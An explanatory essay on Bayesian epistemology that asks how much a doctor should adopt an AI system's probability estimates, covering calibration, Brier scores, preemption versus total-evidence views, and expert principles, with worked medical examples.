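# How far to adopt an AI's probabilities: Bayesian expert principles and opinion pooling

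## Three ways to respond to an AI's probability

Epistemic deference means forming a belief by relying on the judgment of someone better placed to know, as patients do with doctors and almost everyone does with meteorologists. AI systems now supply such judgments too, often as probabilities, and the people who receive them have to decide how much to change their own probabilities in response. Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that treats belief as a matter of degree and applies probability theory to it, offers principles about when to adopt an expert's probability and formulas for combining the probabilities of several people.

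A doctor examines a patient and puts the probability of a disease at 0.40. An AI system that has processed the patient's record reports 0.20. The doctor can adopt 0.20 regardless of their earlier estimate, which is complete deference. They can keep 0.40 and ignore the report. Or they can let the report influence their probability without determining it, which is partial deference. The result of partial deference need not lie between 0.20 and 0.40, and in some cases the right answer is outside that range.

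The right response depends on what information the doctor and the AI each have and how well they judge it. Suppose the AI had all of the doctor's information, including the notes of the examination, and has a better record of judging such evidence. Then the doctor has little reason to keep 0.40, which is a worse reading of the same facts. Suppose instead that the AI had only the patient's age and sex, and that 0.20 is the rate of the disease among people of that age and sex. The doctor already took that rate into account in reaching 0.40, so the AI's report adds nothing and the doctor should stay at 0.40. Real cases are usually less clear-cut. The AI may have compared the patient's scan with many thousands of others, which no doctor can do, while the patient may have told the doctor about a symptom that nobody entered in the record. Neither probability then reflects all the evidence.

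*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) describes two opposite mistakes. Blind deference leaves people relying on systems with hidden errors or biases, and irrational scepticism makes them reject better judgments in favour of worse ones. Philosophers disagree about how to avoid these mistakes. On the preemption view, an authority's judgment replaces one's own reasons, while on the total evidence view it is one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. Complete deference is a natural numerical version of preemption, but the total evidence view has no such obvious counterpart, because "weigh it with the rest" does not specify a number.

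### Credences and evidence

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* offers two ways to make the number concrete. The first is that a credence of 0.40 that a patient has a disease makes it acceptable to pay up to $40 for a bet that returns $100 if the patient has it. The second treats a credence as an estimate of a truth value, where 1 is true and 0 is false, so a credence is more accurate the closer it is to the proposition's actual truth value. Most Bayesians accept two core norms. Credences held at one time must obey the laws of probability, so none can be negative, and if exactly one of a set of possibilities must be true, the credences in them must add up to 1. When new evidence comes in, credences must change by conditionalization.

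That rule uses conditional probability. The probability of H given E, written P(H | E), is the probability that H and E are both true divided by the probability of E. *Conditionalization*, a chapter for *The Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*, states the rule that if E is everything a person learns, their new credence in any proposition should equal their old credence in it given E. If a doctor learns of a positive test, and also learns that a colleague ran ten tests and passed on only the positive one, E has to include both facts.

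Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009), in *Likelihood ratios*, give a worked case from eye medicine. In south India about 2.5% of people over 40 have primary open-angle glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. A certain scan of the nerve fibres comes out positive for about 60% of people with the disease and 3% of people without it. So of 1,000 people, 25 have glaucoma and 15 of them get a positive scan, while of the 975 others about 29 do. A positive scan places the patient in a group of 44 people, 15 of whom are ill, and a clinician who started at 0.025 should move to about 0.34. (Parikh and colleagues round along the way and arrive at 0.375.)

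Odds make the arithmetic shorter. The odds of a proposition are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 0.40 corresponds to odds of 2 to 3, and 0.20 to odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable the evidence is if the proposition is true than if it is false. For the scan it is 0.60 divided by 0.03, or 20. The general rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) derives, is that the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

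new odds = 1/39 × 20 ≈ 0.51, and new probability = 0.51 / 1.51 ≈ 0.34.

Two clinicians who disagree about how common glaucoma is can still agree on the likelihood ratio of 20. If they do, any disagreement left after the scan comes from their different prior probabilities.

With several findings, the doctor multiplies the odds of illness by each likelihood ratio in turn. Parikh and colleagues combine raised eye pressure (6.25), a damaged-looking optic disc (20) and the scan (20), and reach a probability of 98.7%. This method is valid only if the findings are independent given whether the patient is ill. That is doubtful here because the look of the disc and the scan both reflect the loss of the same nerve fibres, so 98.7% is probably too high. Similarly, if an AI drew on a test that the doctor has already used, treating its report as fresh evidence counts that test twice.

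Another difficulty is that the AI's 0.20 is a probability, while the rule requires a likelihood ratio. The doctor can in principle conditionalize on the AI's report of 0.20, but they would need to know how often the AI reports 0.20 for ill patients who look to the doctor just like this one, and how often it does so for healthy patients who look the same. Hardly any doctor has those figures. Much of the theory of deference consists of attempts to do without them.

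### What makes a forecast good

An obvious question about the AI is whether it is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the events to which it gives a probability of 70% happen, and likewise for every other probability it uses. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) uses a broader definition, on which forecasts are calibrated for a set of events if they add up to the number of those events that occur. The familiar definition applies this test separately to each group of events given the same probability.

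Perfectly calibrated forecasts can still be of little use. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (Masnadi-Shirazi, 2013) retells an example from the statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg. In a place where it rains on half of all days, one forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day. Another gives 100% on the days it rains and 0% on the days it doesn't. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps someone choose a dry day for a picnic.

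The Brier score reflects the difference. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over many forecasts, and lower is better. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed it for the US Weather Bureau, in a version that adds the errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to misreport what they thought, and under this one a forecaster expects the best score from reporting their actual credence.

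The average score splits into two parts. The first is miscalibration, the squared gap between each stated probability and the frequency with which the event follows it. The second measures how much uncertainty remains after the forecast. If the event follows a given forecast with frequency f, this part is f × (1 − f), which is largest at f = 0.5 and zero at f = 0 or 1. Adding two less extreme forecasters to the example shows how the parts trade off.

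| Forecaster, where it rains on half of all days | Miscalibration | Remaining uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always states 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| States 0.8 or 0.2, and is calibrated | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| States 1 or 0, and is right on 80% of days | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| States 1 or 0, and is always right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The overconfident forecaster in the third row is miscalibrated but still beats the calibrated one in the first. A listener who knows the record can also easily correct the overconfidence by reading every 1 as 0.8 and every 0 as 0.2. No such correction would help with the forecaster who always states 0.5, because those forecasts contain no information about which days will be wet.

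If two forecasters are both calibrated, the more informative one better separates the occasions when the event happens from those when it does not. Masnadi-Shirazi calls this property refinement. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) calls it resolution, and proves that a forecast containing more information has higher resolution. So a good calibration record is not enough to justify the doctor's deference to an AI. If 20% of the patients at a clinic have the disease, an AI that gave every patient a probability of 0.20 would be perfectly calibrated, but the doctor would learn nothing from it about any particular patient.

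It also means that the doctor and the AI can disagree about this patient while both are calibrated. Of the patients to whom the doctor gives 0.40, 40% have the disease, and of those to whom the AI gives 0.20, 20% do. This patient belongs to both groups. The doctor wants to know how common the disease is among patients who get 0.40 from the doctor *and* 0.20 from the AI, but if those patients are only a small part of each group, the two calibration records barely constrain that frequency.

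### Belief, action and authority

So far the question has been what the doctor should believe. It is easy to confuse this with the questions of whose probability to act on and who should make the decision.

The right action depends on the stakes as well as the credence. In an example from Höltgen, a person loses 3 units of wellbeing by going without an umbrella on a wet day and 1 unit by carrying one on a dry day. If the probability of rain is p, the expected loss is 3p without the umbrella and 1 − p with it, so the person should take it whenever p is above 0.25. If failing to treat the disease is likewise three times as bad as treating a healthy patient, the doctor should treat at 0.40 but not at 0.20, so the disagreement with the AI changes the decision. If failing to treat is nineteen times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.05. The doctor should then treat at either probability and can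 leave the disagreement unresolved.

People can also have reasons to act on a probability that is not their own. A hospital might have its doctors order a biopsy only when the AI's figure is above 0.25, because it wants to treat similar patients alike or can audit the AI's record more easily than each doctor's hunches. A doctor who follows that policy orders no biopsy for this patient but can still think the probability is 0.40.

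Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, argues against inferring authority, or the right to decide, from superior knowledge. Estlund calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and the doctor's expertise is at most a good reason to consent. By the same reasoning, a doctor who adopted every probability an AI produced would not be giving it the right to choose the treatment. Authority can also exist without deference in belief. In Estlund's example, a jailer has a duty not to free a prisoner whom a jury convicted after a properly conducted trial, even if the verdict is wrong.

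An organisation may have grounds for leaving a decision with a person even when the AI would choose better. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an employer who can give a decision to a human worker or to an AI whose choices fit the employer's aims more closely. The worker has to put in effort to find out what the options are worth. An employer who wants that effort is more likely to give the worker the decision, and may even spend less on making the AI reliable. This theoretical result is about incentives, not about whether the worker should believe the AI.

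### The problem of partial deference

If the only question is what to believe, partial deference seems sensible whenever the doctor and the AI each have something the other lacks, but it is hard to say what partial deference requires. Lange proposes that people defer to a reliable AI by default, and withhold or revisit that deference in four situations: the question lies outside the domain in which the AI has proved itself, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider. The doctor who has heard of an unrecorded symptom is in the fourth situation. Lange suggests giving the AI the new information and asking again, or weighing one's own reasoning against its conclusion. Asking again is good advice if the system can take in the information. Otherwise the doctor has to do the weighing, and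 Lange does not specify what credence should result.

If a rule only tells a doctor to give the AI some weight, the doctor could claim to follow it by moving from 0.40 to 0.39 or to 0.21. A doctor who never wanted to listen to the AI could therefore comply while barely changing their estimate. The rule "Adopt the AI's probability" is exact, but a doctor who follows it discards whatever they knew. Can a rule for partial deference be exact enough to guide anyone without requiring them to adopt the AI's probability outright or allowing them to ignore it?

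## The case for letting the AI's judgment replace one's own

Some philosophers would say that the doctor's own estimate should get no weight. They argue that if the AI judges such cases better, giving the doctor's estimate any weight will only make the doctor wrong more often. This is the main argument for preemption, a view that began as a theory about law and government.

### From obeying the law to believing an expert

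The legal philosopher Joseph Raz wanted to explain how a government's orders could give people reasons to act. His answer, quoted in Keren's *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, is that one person normally has authority over another if the other would do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, by following the authority's directives than by acting on those reasons directly. People who accept such an authority let its directives replace their own reasons. Linda Zagzebski extended the theory to belief in a 2012 book. She gives the example of a driver at a red light, retold in Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018). A driver who accepts the law's authority still knows that they are in a hurry and that a ticket would be expensive, but they stop because the law requires it, without weighing the law against those reasons.

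Zagzebski thinks people should treat an expert's belief in the same way. In *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) splits the view into two demands. The first is that someone who learns what an authority believes should adopt that belief. The second is that they should replace all their own reasons on the matter with the single reason that the authority believes it. A doctor who weighs the examination and the AI's report together, and happens to end up at the AI's 0.20, meets the first demand but not the second, having adopted the AI's credence without giving up any reasons. For Zagzebski, a person may treat someone as an authority if they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out themselves.

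Keren accepts preemption but thinks Zagzebski defends it badly. One argument for preemption is that if we tell someone to believe a scientist on the scientist's authority, we can't also blame them for not weighing all the evidence. Trust in general seems to require lowering one's guard in this way, since parents who install cameras throughout the house don't trust the babysitter. Jäger replies that trust comes in degrees, and that parents can lower their guard without dropping it completely, for example by doing without the cameras but phoning home once in the evening.

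Keren also sees a limit to the comparison with law. A government can create a duty to drive on the left by ordering people to do so, but an expert can't create a good reason to believe something just by asserting it. If the expert has no good evidence, the assertion is misleading. So a defence of preemption in matters of belief has to show that preemption leads people to the truth. Zagzebski's main attempt to show this is the track-record argument.

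### The track-record argument

Raz devised the argument for someone deciding whether to sell some shares, who gets advice from a better judge of the market. Suppose the investor makes up their own mind first and then gives the adviser's opinion some extra weight. Sometimes that weight tips the decision, and sometimes the investor's own view still wins. Whenever it wins, the investor is relying on the worse judge. Applied to belief, the argument goes:

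1. A person who always adopts the authority's judgment will be right as often as the authority.
2. A person who sometimes keeps their own judgment against the authority's will be right less often than the authority.
3. So a person who wants to be right as often as possible should always adopt the authority's judgment.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. For premise 2, imagine 1,000 X-rays, half of which show a fracture. An AI reads 90% of them correctly and a doctor 70%, whether or not the bone is broken. Their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong on the X-rays that the doctor misreads than on the others.

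| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 630 | 70 |
| Doctor wrong | 270 | 30 |

If the doctor always follows the AI, they are right 900 times. They disagree with it on 340 X-rays, and if they overrule it on a random quarter of those, they are right only 850 times. Each time they overrule the AI, they are nearly four times as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one.

Zagzebski draws a parallel with experiments described by Lackey, in which subjects predict whether a light will flash red or green. When the light is green 75% of the time, people tend to guess green 75% of the time, which makes them right on only 62.5% of flashes (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Rats choose green every time and are right on 75%.

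Keren objects that the investor can only sell or not sell, while a believer can also suspend judgment. A doctor who believes the AI when the two agree and otherwise suspends judgment will have 30 false beliefs instead of 100, but only 630 true beliefs instead of 900. In the 340 disagreements, believing the AI brings 270 true beliefs and 70 false ones. Suspending judgment is therefore the better policy only if a false belief is more than about 3.9 times as bad as a true one is good. Keren acknowledges that the objection depends on people's goals in forming beliefs.

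Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, discusses a different exception, from later work by Lackey: adopt the authority's judgment except when you are sure it is wrong. Hexsel replies that laypeople are often sure of things that are false, and that their certainty may come from knowing little about the subject. The doctor could check their own record to see whether the exception would help. Say they feel sure about 100 of the 1,000 X-rays, and the AI reads 90 of those correctly. If the doctor reads 95 of the 100 correctly, overruling the AI when sure raises the total number of correct readings from 900 to 905. If the doctor reads only 80 correctly, the total falls to 890. Feeling sure is a good reason to overrule the AI only if the doctor is right more often than the AI on the X-rays the doctor feels sure about.

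Defenders of preemption can add that both objections depend on the doctor being able to tell where the AI is likely to be mistaken. A doctor who could reliably pick out its mistakes would be the better judge of those X-rays, so the AI would not be an authority on them. This protects premise 2, but partly by definition, because the premise now covers only the questions on which the AI is the better judge. The doctor still has to find out which questions those are, and can't do so from an overall record of 90% against 70%.

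### From verdicts to probabilities

The track-record argument is good advice about which answer to give, but it doesn't settle how confident to be in that answer. Keren imagines Al, who knows that he would very probably get a certain question wrong and that Sue, a sophomore, is only slightly less likely to. Sue's answer may be the best one available to Al, but that doesn't justify him in believing it. He can use it as his best guess and still give it a low probability.

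The doctor with the X-rays can make a similar distinction. One policy is to have a credence of 0.90 in whatever the AI says, since it is right 90% of the time. But when the doctor and the AI agree, the AI is right on 630 X-rays out of 660, which is about 95%. When they disagree, it is right on 270 out of 340, or about 79%. Likelihood ratios give the same result. The AI's answer has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 and the doctor's has 0.7 / 0.3 = 7/3, so, starting from even odds:

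if they agree: odds = 9 × 7/3 = 21, and probability = 21/22 ≈ 0.955

if they disagree: odds = 9 ÷ 7/3 = 27/7, and probability = 27/34 ≈ 0.794

The doctor should accept the AI's answer in both cases, but with a different credence. A constant credence of 0.90 has an expected Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.090. Using both opinions brings it down to

0.66 × 0.955 × 0.045 + 0.34 × 0.794 × 0.206 ≈ 0.084.

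Keren's third option does badly on this measure, at least if suspending judgment means having a credence of 0.5. A credence of 0.5 scores 0.25 in the cases of disagreement, which is worse than 0.175 for the unadjusted credence of 0.90 and 0.164 for a credence of 0.794.

An improvement from 0.090 to 0.084 is small, but it can change what the doctor does. Suppose they put a limb in plaster only if the probability of a fracture is above 0.85, and otherwise order another scan. If they always use 0.90 when the AI reports a fracture, they will apply plaster every time it does. If they also use their own reading, they will order another scan whenever they see no fracture themselves.

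How much the doctor's reading adds depends on how much less accurate the doctor is than the AI. Jäger remarks that we would not normally call someone who is right 80% of the time an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. The table adds that pair and a case with a nearly perfect AI to the original case, assuming independent errors throughout.

| AI right | Doctor right | Credence in the AI's answer if they agree | Credence in the AI's answer if they disagree | Brier score using the AI's record alone | Brier score using both opinions |
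|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78% | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.160 | 0.124 |
| 90% | 70% | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.090 | 0.084 |
| 99% | 70% | 0.996 | 0.977 | 0.0099 | 0.0098 |

If the AI is right 80% of the time and the doctor 78%, always giving the AI's answer is still the most accurate policy. But when the two disagree, the AI's answer is hardly more likely to be right than a coin toss, and a doctor who gave it a probability of 0.80 would be badly overconfident. If the figures are 99% and 70%, the doctor loses almost nothing by ignoring their own opinion. Preemption is therefore a good approximation when an AI is far better than its user, but a poor one when it is only slightly better.

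All these figures depend on the errors being independent, which is a strong assumption when both readers are looking at the same picture. Suppose instead that, out of 1,000 X-rays, the AI correctly reads every one that the doctor does, plus 200 more. Their records are still 90% and 70%. They now agree on 800 X-rays but are both wrong on 100 of those, so the AI's answer deserves a credence of only 0.875 when they agree. When they disagree, the AI is always right, so this doctor should be *more* confident in the AI when it contradicts them. The doctor's reading is still informative, but it moves the probability in the opposite direction from the independent case. The doctor can't tell from the two overall records which situation they are in.

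The same example is a problem for one of the arguments against preemption. Jäger reports Katherine Dormandy's argument that an authority's belief and a further reason of one's own together support a proposition better than the authority's belief alone. As Jäger states it, the two reasons must be consistent and logically independent, and neither may make the other less probable. The AI's reading and the doctor's meet those conditions when their errors overlap in this way, yet together they support a fracture less (0.875) than the AI's reading alone (0.90). Critics of preemption are right that one's own reasons can matter when an authority agrees, but agreement doesn't always add support.

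### Evidence that the authority has already used

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend a narrower form of preemption, which Hexsel restates in terms of credences. On this view, a layperson who learns an authority's credence gains a reason to adopt it. They must also stop using their own evidence from the authority's field, unless they have reason to believe that the authority ignored it. They can still use evidence from outside the field.

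Their argument, as Hexsel reconstructs it, is that the layperson should give no weight to evidence the authority has already considered. If the layperson gave it any weight, their credence would differ at least slightly from the authority's. But the layperson has reason to think the authority is better at both collecting and judging such evidence, and hence that the authority's credence is more accurate. It would be irrational to choose the credence one expects to be less accurate.

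Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, gives the example of a pupil who learns of Einstein's discovery about simultaneity. The discovery conflicts with the pupil's everyday experience, but Einstein had everyday experience too and presumably took it into account. Grundmann adds that the pupil must have no reason to think that they have relevant evidence Einstein lacked, that Einstein relied on considerations from outside physics, or that the same evidence could rationally support more than one conclusion.

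A numerical example shows where this argument is correct. A doctor starts at even odds on a diagnosis and has a test result with a likelihood ratio of 7/3, which raises their probability to 0.70. The AI, also starting at even odds, has that result and a second, independent one with a ratio of 27/7. Its odds are 7/3 × 27/7 = 9, so it reports 0.90. If the doctor now multiplies those odds by 7/3, they get 21, or a probability of 0.95, which counts the first test twice. The correct credence is the AI's 0.90.

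The doctor can reach 0.90 without discarding any evidence, though, by conditionalizing on everything they know, including the fact that the AI used the first test. That test is good evidence on its own, but it makes no further difference once the doctor knows a well-formed credence that already includes it. The total evidence view and preemption therefore recommend the same credence here. This also helps with a dispute Hexsel reports. Lackey holds that a layperson could give their own evidence some weight and still end up at the authority's credence, while Hexsel can't see how evidence with any weight could fail to move the credence. The test has weight before the doctor hears from the AI and none afterwards, so each is right about one stage.

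Grundmann thinks that when a layperson meets an expert, the expert has typically already considered what the layperson knows. Jäger is more doubtful, and retells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot had to plan a long flight. After careful calculation, Bocheński proposed a route at 9,500 feet. The instructor called this nonsense, told him to take a different route at 5,500 feet, gave no explanation and took off. Bocheński followed, though he had little sign that the instructor had considered his reasons. A doctor who receives a probability of 0.20 from an AI, with no explanation, may know equally little about what went into it.

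A layperson can also gather some evidence as well as any expert can. Suppose an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, and a layperson looks up at a clear sky and sees no comet. Constantin and Grundmann let the layperson use this observation because a question anyone can answer by looking is no longer within the astronomer's special domain. Jäger finds this odd, because the astronomer would then lose their authority even if the layperson looked up and saw the comet. A Bayesian can let the layperson use the observation without redrawing the domain, because looking at the sky provides strong evidence that the astronomer didn't have when making the prediction, whether or not the comet appears.

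### Four thousand pills an hour

The best-known objection to preemption is about a doctor who has always given good advice but one day tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of their life. The patient regards the doctor as an authority on medicine. If the doctor's judgment replaces the patient's own, it seems the patient has to believe the doctor.

Zagzebski answers that the patient can withdraw the judgment that the doctor is an authority. Similarly, in *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) would follow a weather forecaster who was confident of snow, but would conclude that one who was confident it would rain eggplants was crazy. Almost anyone could say something that would destroy our trust in them, so Elga thinks it is rarely reasonable to defer to a person *whatever* they might say.

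Lackey doubts that preemption allows this answer. If the doctor's word has replaced everything the patient believed about pills, the patient seems to have nothing left that would make the advice seem crazy. A partial reply is that the patient still has the old reasons but isn't supposed to use them. That isn't enough, because a patient who notices that the advice is absurd but may not act on it is no better off.

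The requirement can be read narrowly or widely. On the narrow reading, once the patient judges that the doctor is an authority on a question, they must believe the doctor's answer. On the wide reading, they must only avoid rejecting the answer while still regarding the doctor as an authority on the question. They can do so by accepting the answer or by ceasing to regard the doctor as an authority. The wide reading allows for Zagzebski's reply, but it doesn't specify which of the two the patient should do.

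Conditionalization can. Let the patient's credence that the doctor is sound, meaning competent, sober and sincere, be 0.99. A sound doctor has a probability of one in a million of giving such advice, and an unsound doctor one in a thousand. Then

new odds = 99 × (0.000001 / 0.001) = 0.099, and new probability = 0.099 / 1.099 ≈ 0.09.

A single piece of advice lowers the patient's trust from 99% to about 9%. If they had started at 99.99%, they would still be at about 91%, but even then they should leave the pills alone, because a sound doctor who says such a thing has probably misspoken. A patient who started at exactly 100% would stay there whatever the doctor said.

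In this calculation, the patient loses trust in the doctor because unsound doctors are so much more likely than sound ones to give the advice. The strangeness of the advice would not be enough on its own. Grundmann describes a rope that fits tightly around the equator. If someone makes it 12 metres longer, it will stand an average of 1.9 metres off the ground. Most people expect almost no gap, and the answer sounds absurd to many who hear it. Yet a competent mathematician will give that answer every time, so hearing it is no reason to distrust the mathematician. Grundmann concludes that the outrageousness of an expert's claim is not in itself a reason to reject it.

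Grundmann also thinks Zagzebski's answer fails as it stands, because people can't use reasons that an authority has replaced to argue that the person isn't an authority. Someone who sees red objects, and then learns that a red lamp is shining on them, can't show that there is no lamp by looking again and finding that the objects still seem red. So the patient needs reasons from outside medicine. Perhaps other doctors disagree, or the advice contradicts itself, or it conflicts with another science. (Arithmetic would do, since 4,000 pills an hour is more than one a second.)

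This restriction is hard to combine with the Bayesian calculation. The figures of one in a million and one in a thousand come from the patient's rough knowledge of medicine, and without that knowledge the patient would have no likelihood ratio. Grundmann could classify knowledge of what doctors normally prescribe as knowledge about doctors rather than medicine. But if the patient is allowed to use that, they are allowed to use much of what preemption was supposed to exclude.

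### Whether an AI can be an authority

The philosopher Rico Hauswald defends the idea of artificial epistemic authorities, and Lange adopts it. On their kind of account, an authority must be better placed to provide reliable knowledge, but it doesn't need beliefs or an intention to communicate. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues instead that AI systems can't be experts, however accurate their predictions, because they lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. On this view, a person who has successfully made an AI system part of their own thinking forms a hybrid agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, respond to another critic of the comparison between AI and experts. They say the comparison was only ever meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust,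 not that it is an expert, and that something might be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

This dispute matters less than it may seem for deciding what credence to have. A barometer has no understanding of the weather, but people are right to expect rain when its reading drops because they know how its past readings have corresponded with rain. Understanding could matter indirectly if systems that lack it fail more often on unfamiliar cases, but a user can take that lower reliability into account without deciding whether the system is an expert.

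If AI systems can be authorities, preemption applies to them too, within their domains. Lange calls this view AI Preemptionism and rejects it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a broader principle for AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. As the EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* summarises it, such an AI's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, so humanity should defer to its opinion whenever feasible.

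The figures for the AI that is right 99% of the time support Bostrom's principle up to a point, since users of a vastly better judge lose almost nothing by dropping their own opinions. But the principle concerns what a superintelligence believes, and people would see only what it reports. Hexsel makes this distinction in reply to Lackey, who argued that preemption would oblige a patient to believe an abusive gynaecologist's assurance that a procedure was standard practice. Hexsel answers that preemption applies only to what an authority really believes, and the doctor didn't believe the assurance. That protects the principle, but the patient still has to judge whether the doctor is sincere, just as a user would have to judge whether an AI's reports are sincere.

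Lange raises three objections to AI Preemptionism, which are familiar from the debate about human authorities but which Lange thinks are more serious for AI. The first is that an authority may not have considered everything its audience knows. An AI's long record of success can lead users to assume that it must have taken their reasons into account, and its opacity makes that assumption hard to check. Constantin and Grundmann's version already forbids users to preempt evidence when they have reason to suspect the AI never had it, but Lange's concern is that users won't suspect this.

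Lange's second objection builds on Lackey's point that preemption can trap people in irrational communities. Someone who grew up among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that they will do best by believing what the group's leaders believe. Jäger answers that such leaders aren't authorities, because they aren't better placed to know, but admits that this doesn't help the follower in practice. Lange thinks AI could make the problem worse, because it can shape what people see and shows none of the hesitation or self-doubt that might alert them to a mistake. An AI that reports probabilities does give one such sign, since 0.55 indicates much more doubt than 0.95, but the sign is useful only if the probabilities are well calibrated.

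The third objection concerns the user's own reasoning. A doctor who adopts an AI's diagnosis without knowing its basis gives up their own reasons and gets none in return. The diagnosis may be just as accurate, so the doctor mainly loses understanding. Jäger points out that good teachers want pupils to see where their reasons went wrong, not simply to swap them for the teacher's verdict. Accuracy may also suffer in the long run. Lange worries that specialists who always defer will lose the skills they need to notice when an AI fails.

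Lange therefore prefers a total evidence view, and requires an AI to show sustained accuracy in its domain, allow continuing checks on its reliability, and give users some way to notice when they should stop deferring. Lange thinks few systems meet that standard, though some clinically tested imaging tools come close.

The rule Lange states involves less weighing of evidence than that view suggests. Users withhold or revisit deference in four exceptional cases, such as when the AI shows signs of bias, and defer in all others. If none of these exceptions applies, a doctor whose own probability is 0.40 should adopt the AI's 0.20, as they would under AI Preemptionism.

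Lange's exception for evidence that the AI plausibly didn't consider applies however weak or strong that evidence is. Suppose the AI's 0.20 already reflects everything the doctor knew, and the patient then mentions a new symptom. A symptom with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 should raise the probability from 0.20 to about 0.22, and one with a ratio of 6 should raise it to 0.60. Under the exception, the doctor should reconsider in both cases, even though the AI's figure is still almost exactly right after the weaker symptom.

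## Principles for adopting an expert's probability

Bayesians express complete deference as a condition on what the doctor thinks before the AI reports anything. Let C stand for the doctor's credences at that time, and p for the proposition that the patient has the disease. The doctor satisfies the expert principle if, for every number x that might turn out to be the AI's credence,

C(p | the AI's credence in p is x) = x.

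If such a doctor then learns that the AI's credence is 0.20, and learns nothing else, they end at 0.20. Their own credence in p appears nowhere in the formula, so it makes no difference whether they started at 0.10 or at 0.80. (Assume for now that the AI reports the credence it has.)

Philosophers have proposed principles of this form for several kinds of expert. The best known is David Lewis's Principal Principle of 1980, which treats objective chance as the expert. Gallow's *Local and Global Deference* explains that, under this principle, someone who knows that the chance of heads is 0.5 should have a credence of 0.5 in heads, unless they have extraordinary evidence. Glimpsing the coin after it has landed would provide such evidence. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed that people should treat their own future credences in the same way. Given that tomorrow morning I will be 70% confident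 that it will rain, I should be 70% confident of it now. Van Fraassen called this Reflection, and the name now also covers similar principles about the whole set of another expert's credences.

In 1988, Haim Gaifman defined an expert, for a given person, as someone whose probabilities that person would adopt just from learning them. Roussos (2020) points out in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema* that this definition doesn't help anyone find out who the experts are. The definition does make expertise relative to the person deferring, so the same AI can be an expert for one doctor and not for a colleague, whatever its record and whether or not it understands medicine.

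### The average of the possible reports

Suppose the doctor knows that the AI will report either 0.20 or 0.70 for this patient, and thinks 0.20 has a probability of 0.6. If they satisfy the expert principle, their credence before the report arrives must be

0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.12 + 0.28 = 0.40.

This follows from the laws of probability. The doctor's credence in p is always the average of the credences they would have given each possible report, weighted by how probable they think each report is. The principle sets those conditional credences equal to the reports themselves. So, in general,

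C(p) = the sum, over every x, of x × C(the AI's credence in p is x).

In other words, the doctor's current credence must equal their expectation of the AI's credence. A doctor whose credence is 0.40 but who thinks the two reports equally likely has an expectation of 0.45, and so violates the principle. They could move to 0.45 now, decide that the low report is more likely than they had thought, or stop deferring completely, and the principle doesn't determine which.

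Suppose 100 patients look to the doctor exactly like this one. The AI gives 0.20 to 60 of them, of whom 12 are ill, and 0.70 to the other 40, of whom 28 are ill. The AI is calibrated within this group, which the doctor's own evidence picks out. That is a much harder test than calibration over all patients, and an AI with an excellent overall record can fail it. Roussos argues that people can reasonably treat experts as calibrated even when they know this isn't quite true, because they usually don't know in which direction the experts err. That is a good argument for a newspaper reader looking at a weather forecast, but less good for a doctor who has seen the AI underestimate the probability of the same disease several times.

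The expert principle constrains the doctor's conditional credences at a single time. The doctor still updates by conditionalizing on everything they learn. If the report of 0.20 arrives with a warning that the scan was too blurred to read, the principle as stated does not specify what to believe given both the report and the warning, so a doctor who ends at 0.35 has not violated it.

### Treating the report as evidence

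A more general Bayesian approach, which statisticians such as Dennis Lindley and Simon French were developing around 1980, treats an expert's report like any other piece of data. The literature calls it supra-Bayesianism. The doctor asks how probable a report of 0.20 would be if the patient were ill, and how probable if the patient were healthy. In the imagined group, 40 patients are ill and 12 of them get 0.20, which is 30%. Of the 60 healthy patients, 48 get 0.20, which is 80%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375, and

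new odds = 2/3 × 0.375 = 0.25, and new probability = 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20.

The doctor arrives at the AI's figure by ordinary conditionalization, without using any principle about experts. With other likelihoods, the same method can lead to partial deference. If the AI gave 0.20 to 40% of the ill patients and 70% of the healthy ones, the likelihood ratio would be 0.57 and the doctor would end at about 0.28.

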